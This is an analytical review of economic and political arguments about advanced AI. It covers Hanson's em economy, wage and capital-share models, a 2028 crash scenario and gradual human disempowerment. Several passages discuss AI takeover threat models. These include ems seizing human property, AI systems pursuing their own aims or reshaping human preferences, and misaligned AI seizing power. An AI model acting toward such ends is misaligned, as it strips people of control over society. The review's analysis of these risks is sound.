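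In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reached a lower figure from the same pages. He set aside four of the 23 quotations, and Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63 per cent. Six of the disagreements came from Caplan's view of ems as robot-like. Hanson says he would be only 31 per cent wrong if Caplan dropped this view, but that figure counts all six claims as correct. Excluding them leaves six disagreements among 13 claims, or 46 per cent. Five pages are a small sample, and one critic's disagreement does not prove a claim wrong, but Caplan is an economist who agreed with Hanson about wages and still rejected much of the rest.

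### How long would ems stay human?

Scott Alexander (2016), the blogger who later rewrote the prose of *AI 2027*, raises a different worry in *Book Review*. He expects employers to change ems until little humanity is left. Hanson allows for tweaks that suppress the sex drive, but Alexander points out that existing drugs can already do this, and that stimulants can keep people focused. Ems have no bodies for drugs to harm, and employers could restore a damaged em from a backup. Employers might even control the reward centres of their workers' brains. Researchers could try each change on thousands of copies. Alexander thinks the result would be an economy of minds that care about nothing except the task in front of them.

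In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that many traits that look wasteful help people work. Workers who take breaks get more done. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems, and those who build relationships at work often do better than those who only complete their tasks. He expects employers to adapt such traits instead of removing them.

This is a good answer for workers with long careers. It is less convincing for spurs, the short-lived copies that Hanson says do most of the work. A copy that will end this evening has no career to advance and much less reason to make friends. It may still need a break, but its employer would have good reason to try versions that don't need one.

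The book's timescale strengthens Alexander's objection. Hanson expects the era to last a year or two, which is one or two thousand years for a typical em. Brain researchers would have all that time, and as many test subjects as they could afford. Hanson answers that brains are too complex for large improvements, and the chapters on em society depend on that assumption. If ems learned to redesign minds within their first subjective century, those chapters would be accurate for only about five weeks of calendar time.

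The length of the era is a loose estimate. Hanson notes that the foraging, farming and industrial eras each contained a similar total number of people, and that each grew faster than the one before. Extending this pattern gives an era of a year or two, but the pattern is based on only three cases.

Caplan considers monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources to get in the way, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that growth rates have already jumped twice by more than a factor of fifty, and that a city or country that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. The past jumps make another large one believable, but they don't show that the economy would double every month. Even if factories could copy their machines in a month, the economy would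 double that fast only if mines, power stations and building sites kept pace.

Even if Hanson is right about growth, humans might not enjoy their wealth for long. He says he can tell them little about what follows the em era, and a forty-year-old at its start could expect to spend most of her remaining life after it. Caplan sees danger sooner. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40 per cent in a single human year. That figure requires about 100 generations, but at 1,000 times human speed a year contains only about 40 generations of 25 years, which makes the risk about 18 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered humans only "a reasonable hope" of a comfortable retirement.

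### What remains if other AI comes first?

Hanson thought ems might be possible in roughly a century and that other AI would take much longer to reach human level. AI researchers he asked informally typically said their own fields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way in twenty years. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers put human-level AI less than 50 years away. He also doubted that copying a brain was the easier route, because aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings as birds do, and projects to simulate a nematode worm, which has a tiny nervous system, had a long record of failure.

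Alexander's doubts have held up well. AI systems that aren't copied from human brains now write software and do a growing range of office work, while nobody has emulated a human being. Hanson argues that ems could still matter if they arrive late. They would run on the same hardware as other AI, and might win back jobs that need the brain's way of integrating many abilities. He thinks the book would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income. He also says it is "pretty crazy" to think that one team will suddenly invent an AI able to do almost everything. But several companies can also develop general systems at about the same time, which could leave ems just as little to do. The bet he offers starts counting only when ems are as cheap as the median human worker, so he can't lose it before then.

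One reader of that post thought ems were unlikely but often returned to the book's economics when imagining a world with abundant language models. Some of Hanson's conclusions also apply to any cheap worker that employers can copy.

| Hanson's conclusion | Does it need emulations? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls to near the running cost | No | Competing suppliers and no effective limit on copying |
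| The economy grows very fast | No | Energy, materials and construction that expand as fast as the workforce |
| Employers train one worker and copy it many times | No | Many jobs that require the same skills |
| Humans live on their investments | No | Secure property rights, and investments to live on |
| Most workers crowd into a few cities | Partly | Very fast workers who must talk to many others without delay |
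| Old workers become inflexible and retire | Yes | Emulated minds that age as brains do |
| Workers marry, worship and form clans | Yes | A human psychology that survives selection and tweaks |

Whether workers are emulations or ordinary software also affects who receives their pay. Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of world income. This only appears to conflict with L Rudolf L's prediction that income will shift from workers to owners, because Hanson's wages go to emulations, who spend most of them on staying in existence. If the workers are ordinary software, their owners collect the money. Human employees lose their wages in both cases.

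Caplan sums up this future as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning plenty for humans and subsistence for machines. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replies that the real division is between capital and labour. A person with no savings would be on the labour side, which does worse. Hanson advises people who want to survive in an em world to diversify their assets away from wages, which is hard for anyone who has only wages.

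The conclusions about costs and signal delays have the strongest support, because readers can check each step without knowing what ems are like. The case for cities is weaker. Signal delays explain why ems who work together would want to be close, but a team could fit in one building. A city of trillions would form only if ems gained from fast contact with a great many others, which Hanson infers from human cities.

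The social details rely more on analogy. Hanson notes that poor farming societies put more weight on religion, hierarchy and hard work than rich ones do, and he expects ems to move in the same direction because they are poor. But ems are poor in the sense that they earn little more than the cost of their hardware. They need not go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. If hunger and insecurity made farmers devout, low wages alone might not have the same effect on ems. Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, calls talk of ems' love lives and religiosity "silly", but his view depends on his own guess about whom employers would copy.

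## What do economic models predict, and which assumptions decide the answer?

Hanson argued mostly in words that competition between copies would push em wages down to near the cost of running an em. Economists usually put such arguments into equations, which show how wages, growth and labour's share of income would change depending on how easily machines can replace workers and how much capital grows. The equations don't establish which conditions will hold, but they show how much the results depend on each one.

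A common starting point is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output per year, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. The parameter a, between 0 and 1, sets capital's weight in production, and r, which can't exceed 1, sets how easily capital and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If this elasticity is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of using machines, firms use about 2 per cent more machines per worker. In a competitive economy the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output, which here is (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − r). Labour's share of income is the wage times L, divided by Y.

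Suppose a is 0.4 and K and L both start at 1. Output is then 1, the wage is 0.6 and workers receive 60 per cent of income, whatever the elasticity. Let capital grow to 100 while labour stays at 1. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so the bracket is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6, and output is 4.6 squared, or about 21. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so the bracket is 0.4/100 + 0.6 = 0.604, and output is 1/0.604, or about 1.66.

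| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Change in wage | Labour's share | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.64 | 2.7-fold rise | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 6.3-fold rise | 60% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 2.8 | 4.6-fold rise | 13% | 18 |
| Infinite | 41 | 0.6 | None | 1.5% | 40 |

(At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).)

So workers could end up with nearly all income or very little of it, depending on one disputed number. But they earn more in the scenario where they get 13 per cent of income than in the one where they get 99 per cent, because total income is so much larger in the first.

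The wage doesn't fall in any row either, because more capital can't reduce wages in this formula. But a change in technology can reduce them. Suppose the economy had built up its 100 units of capital at an elasticity of 0.5, and an invention then made machines perfect substitutes for workers. The wage would drop from 1.64 to 0.6, while output would rise almost 25-fold.

Past evidence favours the top of the table. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States. An extra hammer, for example, adds little without an extra worker to use it. But these studies measured machines that need people to run them, so they can't show what the elasticity would be for machines that run themselves.

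### Bottlenecks, and what happens when the last one goes

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model that change in technology directly. They divide work into very small tasks, such as reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

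With nine units of capital, one of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, their equations give a wage of 1 when machines can do none of the tasks. The wage rises to 3.2 when machines can do half the tasks and to about 4.3 at 70 per cent. It then falls to 3.2 at 80 per cent and to 1 at 90 per cent, where it stays. Output rises throughout, from 1 to 10.

The wage rises at first because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, too many workers crowd into too few tasks. Once more than 90 per cent of tasks are automated, some workers have to do tasks that machines can also do, and they can earn only what a machine would cost for the same work. Workers doing the tasks that machines can't do earn no more than that, because in this model any worker could replace them. So wages can collapse while some work still requires humans.

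More capital can reverse the fall in wages. If capital doubles from nine units to 18 when machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, the wage returns to 3.3. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do every task, more capital no longer raises the wage, which stays at 1 even if capital grows from nine units to nine thousand.

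Their four simulations differ mainly in how many very complex tasks there are. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a plainer summary by Korinek, puts output growth at about 2 per cent a year in the simulation closest to recent history. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, growth becomes up to ten times faster, and wages collapse before full automation arrives. In the fourth simulation, AI quickly takes over much cognitive work but many hard tasks remain, and wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates. The 20-year and five-year timelines come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the simulations are not evidence about when any of this would happen.

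The version closest to history follows *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), which argues that growth is limited by the essential tasks that remain hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else. In the first row of the table, a hundred times as much capital raised output by only 66 per cent, and infinite capital would have raised it by 67. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the bottleneck keeps shrinking but never disappears.

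*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that enough computing power can replicate any human work, and that computing power grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live performance is probably supplementary. Under these assumptions, machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because the computing power needed to replicate it would be worth more elsewhere.

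From then on, a worker's labour is worth the computing power it saves. If a machine needs ten units of computing to do an accountant's job, the accountant can't earn more than those ten units are worth, because her employer would otherwise use the machine. Her wage stops rising with the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

That could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. His capacity figure relies on an estimate for early 2023, but even a hundredfold increase would leave computers with far less capacity than eight billion brains. The share could fall sooner if machines need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

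Restrepo also shows that total wages after AGI can't end up below their level in an economy with no computing power, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh. In the example with nine units of capital, the wage is 1 both before any automation and after full automation, and it is higher in between. Today's workers are somewhere in between, so they could still lose a great deal compared with what they earn now. Restrepo's result also covers only total wages, so accountants could lose while nurses gain, and it assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If AI firms bid up the price of land and energy, the workers in the zone couldn't produce as much as before.

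The models also differ on growth. Restrepo finds that if AI also does the research, output grows at the growth rate of computing power times (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β at 2 and computing power growing by 10 per cent a year, output grows by 15 per cent a year, which is fast but not explosive. Korinek and Suh find that output could explode if machines also do enough of the research. The results differ partly because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, while in Korinek and Suh's model a richer economy can build more capital, which makes it richer again.

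### Who would own the machines?

If most income goes to capital, a household's income depends on what it owns. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because adding capital lowered the returns on it and raised wages. They think he will be right once machines can operate without workers, because adding capital will no longer have those effects.

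The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's capital earned the same rate of return, income would become as unequal as wealth.

But not all capital would do equally well. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help build robots. The gains would go to company shares, which 42 per cent of Americans didn't own in 2022, and especially to private start-ups that ordinary savers can't invest in. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. It could rise further if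 the rich kept saving more. Poor countries would also stop catching up, since they attract investors today with underused labour. To prevent this, Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners can't avoid it by moving their investments.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it will approach 100 per cent. He writes that one way it could is for capital and labour to become perfect substitutes, which would make labour worthless. This isn't quite right, because workers still earn 0.6 in the last row of the table. Their share becomes tiny only because capital has grown so much, so both of his routes to a zero labour share require capital to keep growing.

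His objection to endless growth is better. People stop adding capital when the return no longer covers depreciation and their impatience to spend. AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly, so he suggests depreciation could be 30 per cent a year and impatience 3 per cent. In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on capital starts at 40 per cent and falls towards 16 per cent as capital accumulates. With those rates, investors require 33 per cent, so capital stops growing when it has roughly doubled, and workers still receive about half of all income. If depreciation is only 5 per cent, investors require 8 per cent. The return never falls that low, so capital grows forever and labour's share falls towards zero. The elasticity is the same in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to predict labour's share.

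Albrecht's 30 per cent is probably too high for capital as a whole, which includes buildings and power lines. Obsolescence also has a benefit for investors. Last year's chip loses value because this year's chip does more work for the same money, so the old chip is cheap to replace.

He also argues that a tax on capital would hurt the workers it is meant to help. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest less until the return before tax rises enough to provide it, and workers with fewer machines earn less. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, since people can always spend instead of saving. The problem is serious while most people live on wages, but it matters less as wages shrink as a share of income. When workers receive 13 per cent of income, a tax that takes a tenth of capital income and pays it to them would raise their incomes by two-thirds, before counting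 the investment it discourages.

Trammell and Patel added a note in January 2026 about combining a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone. In the simplest version of their model, the tax wouldn't discourage saving. But they think ownership would still concentrate in a few hands, so the policy would help with incomes but wouldn't spread the power that comes from owning the machines.

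### A crash in 2028?

These models describe the long run and assume that everyone who wants to work finds a job at the going wage. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026, is about what could go wrong before then. James van Geelen of Citrini and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it as a memo from June 2028. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction" in a preface that OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprints.

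*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises Citrini's scenario. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which allows more layoffs. People who used to earn high salaries stop spending and default on their mortgages. Software companies lose their customers and can't repay their loans. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the American stock market has fallen 38 per cent. Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among consumers.

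Share prices fell the next day, and IBM lost about 13 per cent, according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported more cautiously that the memo may have partly caused that week's dip. Investors had other worries too. Brady (2026) reported in *Fortune* that European markets were falling as new American tariffs took effect.

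Several economists replied that the story breaks the rules of accounting. Albrecht points out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for someone, so if a data centre does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owner receives the money. In Citrini's story, AI agents also wipe out the profit margins of the delivery company DoorDash. The journalist Josh Barro answers that customers, drivers and restaurants would then have that money and could spend it.

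This rules out Ghost GDP but not the crash. Output also equalled income during the Great Depression, when both fell together. Whether a crash happens depends on whether the people who receive the income spend or invest it. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that for Citrini to be right, wages must collapse and owners must also leave their profits idle, which they have not done in the past. Idle profits are hard to believe in Citrini's own story, because its companies put their savings straight into more computing.

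Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that falling prices would let people buy more with the money they have, and that the central bank could still stimulate spending. It also argues that AI companies can't earn billions unless most people can afford what they sell. That argument is weak, because the customers could be other companies, governments and the rich. Falling prices also don't reduce what someone owes on her mortgage after she loses her salary. Defaults are therefore the most plausible part of Citrini's story, and how far they spread would depend a lot on how quickly the central bank and the government reacted.

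The remaining dispute is about speed. Flight expects firms to adopt AI slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, as they did with earlier technologies. Replacing office workers everywhere would also take far more computing power than firms use now. The price of computing would then rise, and firms would keep workers wherever computing cost more than their wages.

Restrepo's model allows for both gradual and sudden automation. When computing power is scarce, total wages rise as machines gradually take over work. When it is plentiful and firms lack only the right algorithms, a new algorithm can automate a whole occupation as soon as it arrives, and wages can drop suddenly. Citrini's scenario requires sudden automation across many occupations within two years. *Citrini’s Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the scenario also requires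 developers to solve all the problems of AI reliability during 2026.

Flight's data fit the slower version. Job postings for software engineers were up 11 per cent on a year earlier, and daily use of AI at work was stable. But these figures are from early 2026, so they show only that the spiral hadn't started by then. A milder outcome might be more likely than either a crash or a smooth boom. Lichtenberg mentions the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person grew while wages stagnated. In a pause like that, demand keeps up with output, but workers hardly benefit.

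### If property, states and consumers change too

In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything humans can. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, thinks this is common. He argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that economists change a few numbers in their models and leave the rest of society as it is.

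Property is one of Kulveit's examples. Ownership is often a database record that a state is willing to enforce, so a model that assumes secure property also assumes something about who governs. Consumers are another example. Models measure success by what people want, but AI systems may come to own capital and spend it on their own goals. They may also change what people want. Kulveit compares us to five-year-olds, whose parents can usually talk them into different preferences. The line between capital and labour may also blur, as it did in slave economies, because an AI can be property and also learn, decide and invent.

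Kulveit also criticises the claim that comparative advantage will always leave people with work. According to the theory, even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, because her time is limited. But an AI system can run another copy of itself, so the most anyone would pay a human is the cost of that copy, which he says could be 10,000 times below the minimum wage. Restrepo's equations contain the same ceiling on wages, so the criticism here applies to how people use the theory, not to the theory itself.

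Kulveit calculates that if an analysis takes the usual answer to ten crucial questions for granted, and each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the whole analysis has only a 0.6 per cent chance of being right. This figure holds only if the ten answers are independent and any wrong answer would overturn the result. One commenter on his essay doubted the second condition because he couldn't see how AI consumers, or AI systems that influence what people want, would undermine models that predict very fast growth or a shrinking labour share.

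The commenter is right about those two predictions. They follow mostly from what machines can do and how many of them there are, and they would hold even if AI systems owned themselves. Predictions about who gets rich depend much more on property law. Trammell and Patel's argument requires courts to protect the same families' shares for generations while almost everything else changes. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume both that AI can do everything and that property law stays stable. Both could be true, since AI systems could enforce the law too, but then the outcome would depend on who controls those systems, which the models of wages and capital leave out.

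Even if property rights are secure, people might not receive the income from capital. Suppose a billionaire sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge of it, and instructs them to reinvest all the profits forever. The foundation would break no law and would do what its founder wanted. National accounts would record its profits as capital income, but no human could spend them.

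## What do competition and political power imply?

A foundation run by AI systems could reinvest its profits forever only if some state kept protecting its property. Models of wages and capital assume such a state. Three other arguments concern what would happen to the state itself and who would still have a say in it. The first is that fast-growing groups will displace slow-growing ones. The second is that governments and firms will neglect people whose work they no longer need. The third is that no society can refuse the technology that makes this possible. All three describe a direction in which society would move, but they depend on conditions that politics could change.

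### Why the fastest-growing groups might take over

Selection pressure is the tendency of faster-growing or better-competing actors, institutions or practices to become a larger share of the whole. It operates when groups differ in lasting ways, those differences affect their growth, and nobody restrains the faster-growing groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to artificial minds in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. Much of what people value, such as play, art and perhaps consciousness, might slow growth on balance. Minds without these things could then crowd out minds that have them, even if everybody regretted it.

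How soon this would matter depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose a group starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources, and its resources grow at a continuous rate of 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grow at 2. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of e^(gt) over t years, where g is the difference between the two rates. The group has half of the world's resources when the ratio reaches 1, which requires e^(gt) = 99, so t = ln(99)/g, or about 4.6/g. That is about 460 years when g is 0.01, and about nine years when g is 0.5.

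| Advantage in growth rate | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 240 | 460 | 919 |
| 5 points | 48 | 92 | 184 |
| 50 points | 5 | 9 | 18 |

The group's starting size matters much less than how much faster it grows. Starting with a millionth of the world's resources, it would need about 1,380 years to reach half if it grew one percentage point a year faster than the rest, or 28 years if it grew 50 points faster. That is three times as long as if it started with 1 per cent, which is ten thousand times more. Hanson's em economy, doubling every month, would go from 1 per cent of the world economy to half in under seven months if the rest barely grew.

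We can infer very little about the future from a one-point advantage. Few institutions last 460 years, and rivals would have centuries to copy whatever made the group grow. The group might also run short of land or customers. Its neighbours could cancel the advantage with a yearly levy of about 1 per cent of its wealth. To cancel a 50-point advantage, they would have to take about 39 per cent every year, and they would have less than a decade to start. So the argument is worrying mainly if AI makes some groups grow much faster than others and the slower groups can't catch up.

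Political scientist Allan Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism gives a reason to expect states to use such an advantage. It holds that economic and military competition limits which technologies and institutions a society can keep. A government may build a weapon it dislikes because its neighbour has one. Dafoe allows that human choice also matters, depending on the scale of analysis. Competition might explain why nearly every large state adopted railways and a professional army, but it can't explain what one parliament did in a particular year.

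### When rulers no longer need people's work

Competition between states may have been good for ordinary people so far. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks it helped produce democracy, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. If AI systems do the work and the fighting, a state gains much less by treating its citizens well.

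Duvenaud co-wrote *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. In this scenario, firms replace workers, and later managers, with AI because it is cheaper or better. AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. Governments rely on AI to draft laws, run offices and keep order, so they need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These changes reinforce each other. For example, people without wages have less influence over politicians, and politicians who don't need their taxes have less reason to protect their incomes.

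The effect on culture is less obvious. A culture that ruined its members' health or persuaded them not to work used to lose out to others, because it depended on them to survive. If AI systems can keep a culture going by themselves, such a culture would no longer have this disadvantage.

People would lose control in this way only if AI can replace them in most of the roles that institutions depend on, institutions have served people largely because they needed them, and anyone who still keeps people in charge loses out to competitors. Loss of control doesn't follow if voters, owners or laws can make institutions serve human interests even when those institutions no longer need people.

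Luke Drago's January 2025 essay *The Intelligence Curse* made the incentives of the powerful more explicit. Drago started from L Rudolf L's claim that AI would reduce the incentive to care about humans, and compared the future to rentier states, which live mostly on income from a resource such as oil. These states tend to raise ordinary people's living standards less than countries with more varied economies do. A ruler who lives on oil needs wells, a port, some engineers and a loyal army, while schools for everyone else cost money and bring in little. With AI, such a ruler might not need the engineers or the army either.

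Drago and Rudolf Laine (L Rudolf L) expanded the essay into a series with the same title. In their account, companies first stop hiring junior staff, then lay people off from the bottom up. Today's power structures may become permanent, leaving no way for anyone to rise.

Norway is the obvious counterexample to the comparison with oil states, because it has a great deal of oil and looks after its citizens well. It was already a working democracy when it found oil, and the state still needed its citizens as workers and taxpayers afterwards. Norway therefore suggests that good institutions can survive sudden wealth from a resource, but it can't show that they would survive if the state stopped needing people altogether, because no country has been in that situation.

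### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects in detail to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. It accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that somebody would still own the machines. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax away more than half. AI might produce most culture, but people with money would still choose what to buy.

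On this view, ordinary people could lose nearly all their power, but owners and officials would keep theirs. The critic asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. These leaders are few enough to make a deal. The critic guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is ten times as likely as a future in which developers learn to make AI pursue the goals people intend but everyone loses power anyway.

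This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. But it offers little reassurance to people who are neither presidents nor large shareholders, and the critic agrees that they could lose out without anyone plotting against them.

The critic also tried to write the strongest version of the argument. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Using AI systems that partly pursue their own aims is profitable. People who use them come to believe that this is fine, and that an AI system that wants to make paperclips may as well have the resources to do so. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Competition thus selects for certain beliefs among people. The objectors have centuries to persuade the others if their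 wealth grows one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's, but only a few years if the gap is 50 points. The critic doesn't estimate the gap, although one of the critic's main complaints is that the original paper never establishes how strong the competition would be.

AI might also not stay flawed in the required way for long enough. If its goals were badly wrong, it might seize power, and if they were right, it would warn people and help them. The gradual version needs AI to remain somewhat unreliable for years, even as millions of AI systems work on making AI more reliable. But their progress would help only if companies wanted to sell the more truthful product, and customers might prefer flattery.

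Voters could also protect themselves, but only if governments obey election results. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, the "A-corp". It responds to the objection that A-corps could come to control much of the economy by arguing that governments can redistribute the wealth to people who lose their jobs, and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But if Drago is right about incentives, the people who control the police and the treasury would have less and less reason to obey election results.

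*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. It also warns against treating all dependence on AI as a loss of power, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. For example, a city that lets AI run its water supply is still in charge if it can switch to another operator within a week, but the council's right to dismiss the operator gives it little control if nobody else understands the system.

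People may fight back before they lose power. Jedlička recalls the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled, and he cites the industrial action by American screenwriters in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their laws and welfare systems differ so much. A loss of power in one of them need not spread to the others.

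By his own account, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes can do more, but they work because the employer needs the strikers. If AI could write the scripts, a screenwriters' strike would cost the studios very little. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, when most people haven't yet felt any harm. This is a problem for the critic's suggestion that society can wait and deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears, because the people with most reason to act would become easier to ignore as the evidence improved.

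### Could a society refuse the technology?

All of this assumes that societies will build AI that replaces people. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize aims to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that societies have no choice. They think humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and that people can only speed this up or delay it.

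Their first premise is that each invention depends on earlier ones and tends to appear soon after those exist. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

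Barnett and colleagues' second premise is that societies can't forgo a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but it could use coal and gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. American officials tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and failed within five years. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like an exception, but they argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an edge, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against the premise.

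They argue that replacing workers with AI would bring a large, immediate advantage. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that full automation is inevitable. This conclusion would be wrong if AI that assists people stayed competitive, or if the countries able to build AI that replaces workers agreed not to and could check on each other.

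In *Technocalvinism*, an October 2025 reply, Drago calls the position unfalsifiable because it treats the advantage of any technology a society adopts as decisive, and the advantage of any it doesn't adopt as too small. This is a fair criticism of the historical examples, which were chosen with their outcomes already known. The claim could still be tested by measuring a technology's advantage first and then watching whether societies adopt it.

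Drago offers cases on the other side, such as Mesoamerica, where people put wheels on toys and built long paved roads but never used carts. *No True Scotland* collects similar cases from premodern societies and argues that they should make us think more paths are viable than we would naively assume, though it takes seriously doubts about whether they apply to modern times. Those doubts are considerable here, because a society can manage without carts for centuries if its neighbours have none either, whereas modern governments watch each other's technology closely.

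Renewable energy is a better modern case. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power when it couldn't compete with coal, and now it can. So deliberate effort can change which technology is cheapest. But the change took decades, and AI companies may not leave that much time. Drago adds that the market for tools that assist workers is strongest while ordinary people still have money to spend on them.

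Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Drago co-founded the company Workshop Labs and wants talented engineers to build AI that helps people keep their jobs. Under Mechanize's argument, people can still hasten the outcome, which is what the company is hiring them to do, so Drago isn't quite right when he suggests that Mechanize wouldn't need to persuade anybody if it believed its own argument.

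Even if full automation is inevitable, much about society is still undecided. Barnett and colleagues expect abundance and cures for disease. *Water Above the Ocean* also argues that technology largely determines history, but gives this as a reason to fear governments that don't depend on their citizens' work. A delay could also change the result, because a country that put off automation for twenty years and used the time to give every citizen shares in its AI companies would be very different when automation came.

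### What could stop these forces

The most familiar remedy is an agreement between the competitors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a July 2025 workshop on society after AGI where researchers debated the prospects for such an agreement. Morgan MacInnes presented work with Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied that an equilibrium in which citizens keep their welfare can exist under some conditions, such as when only two states compete.

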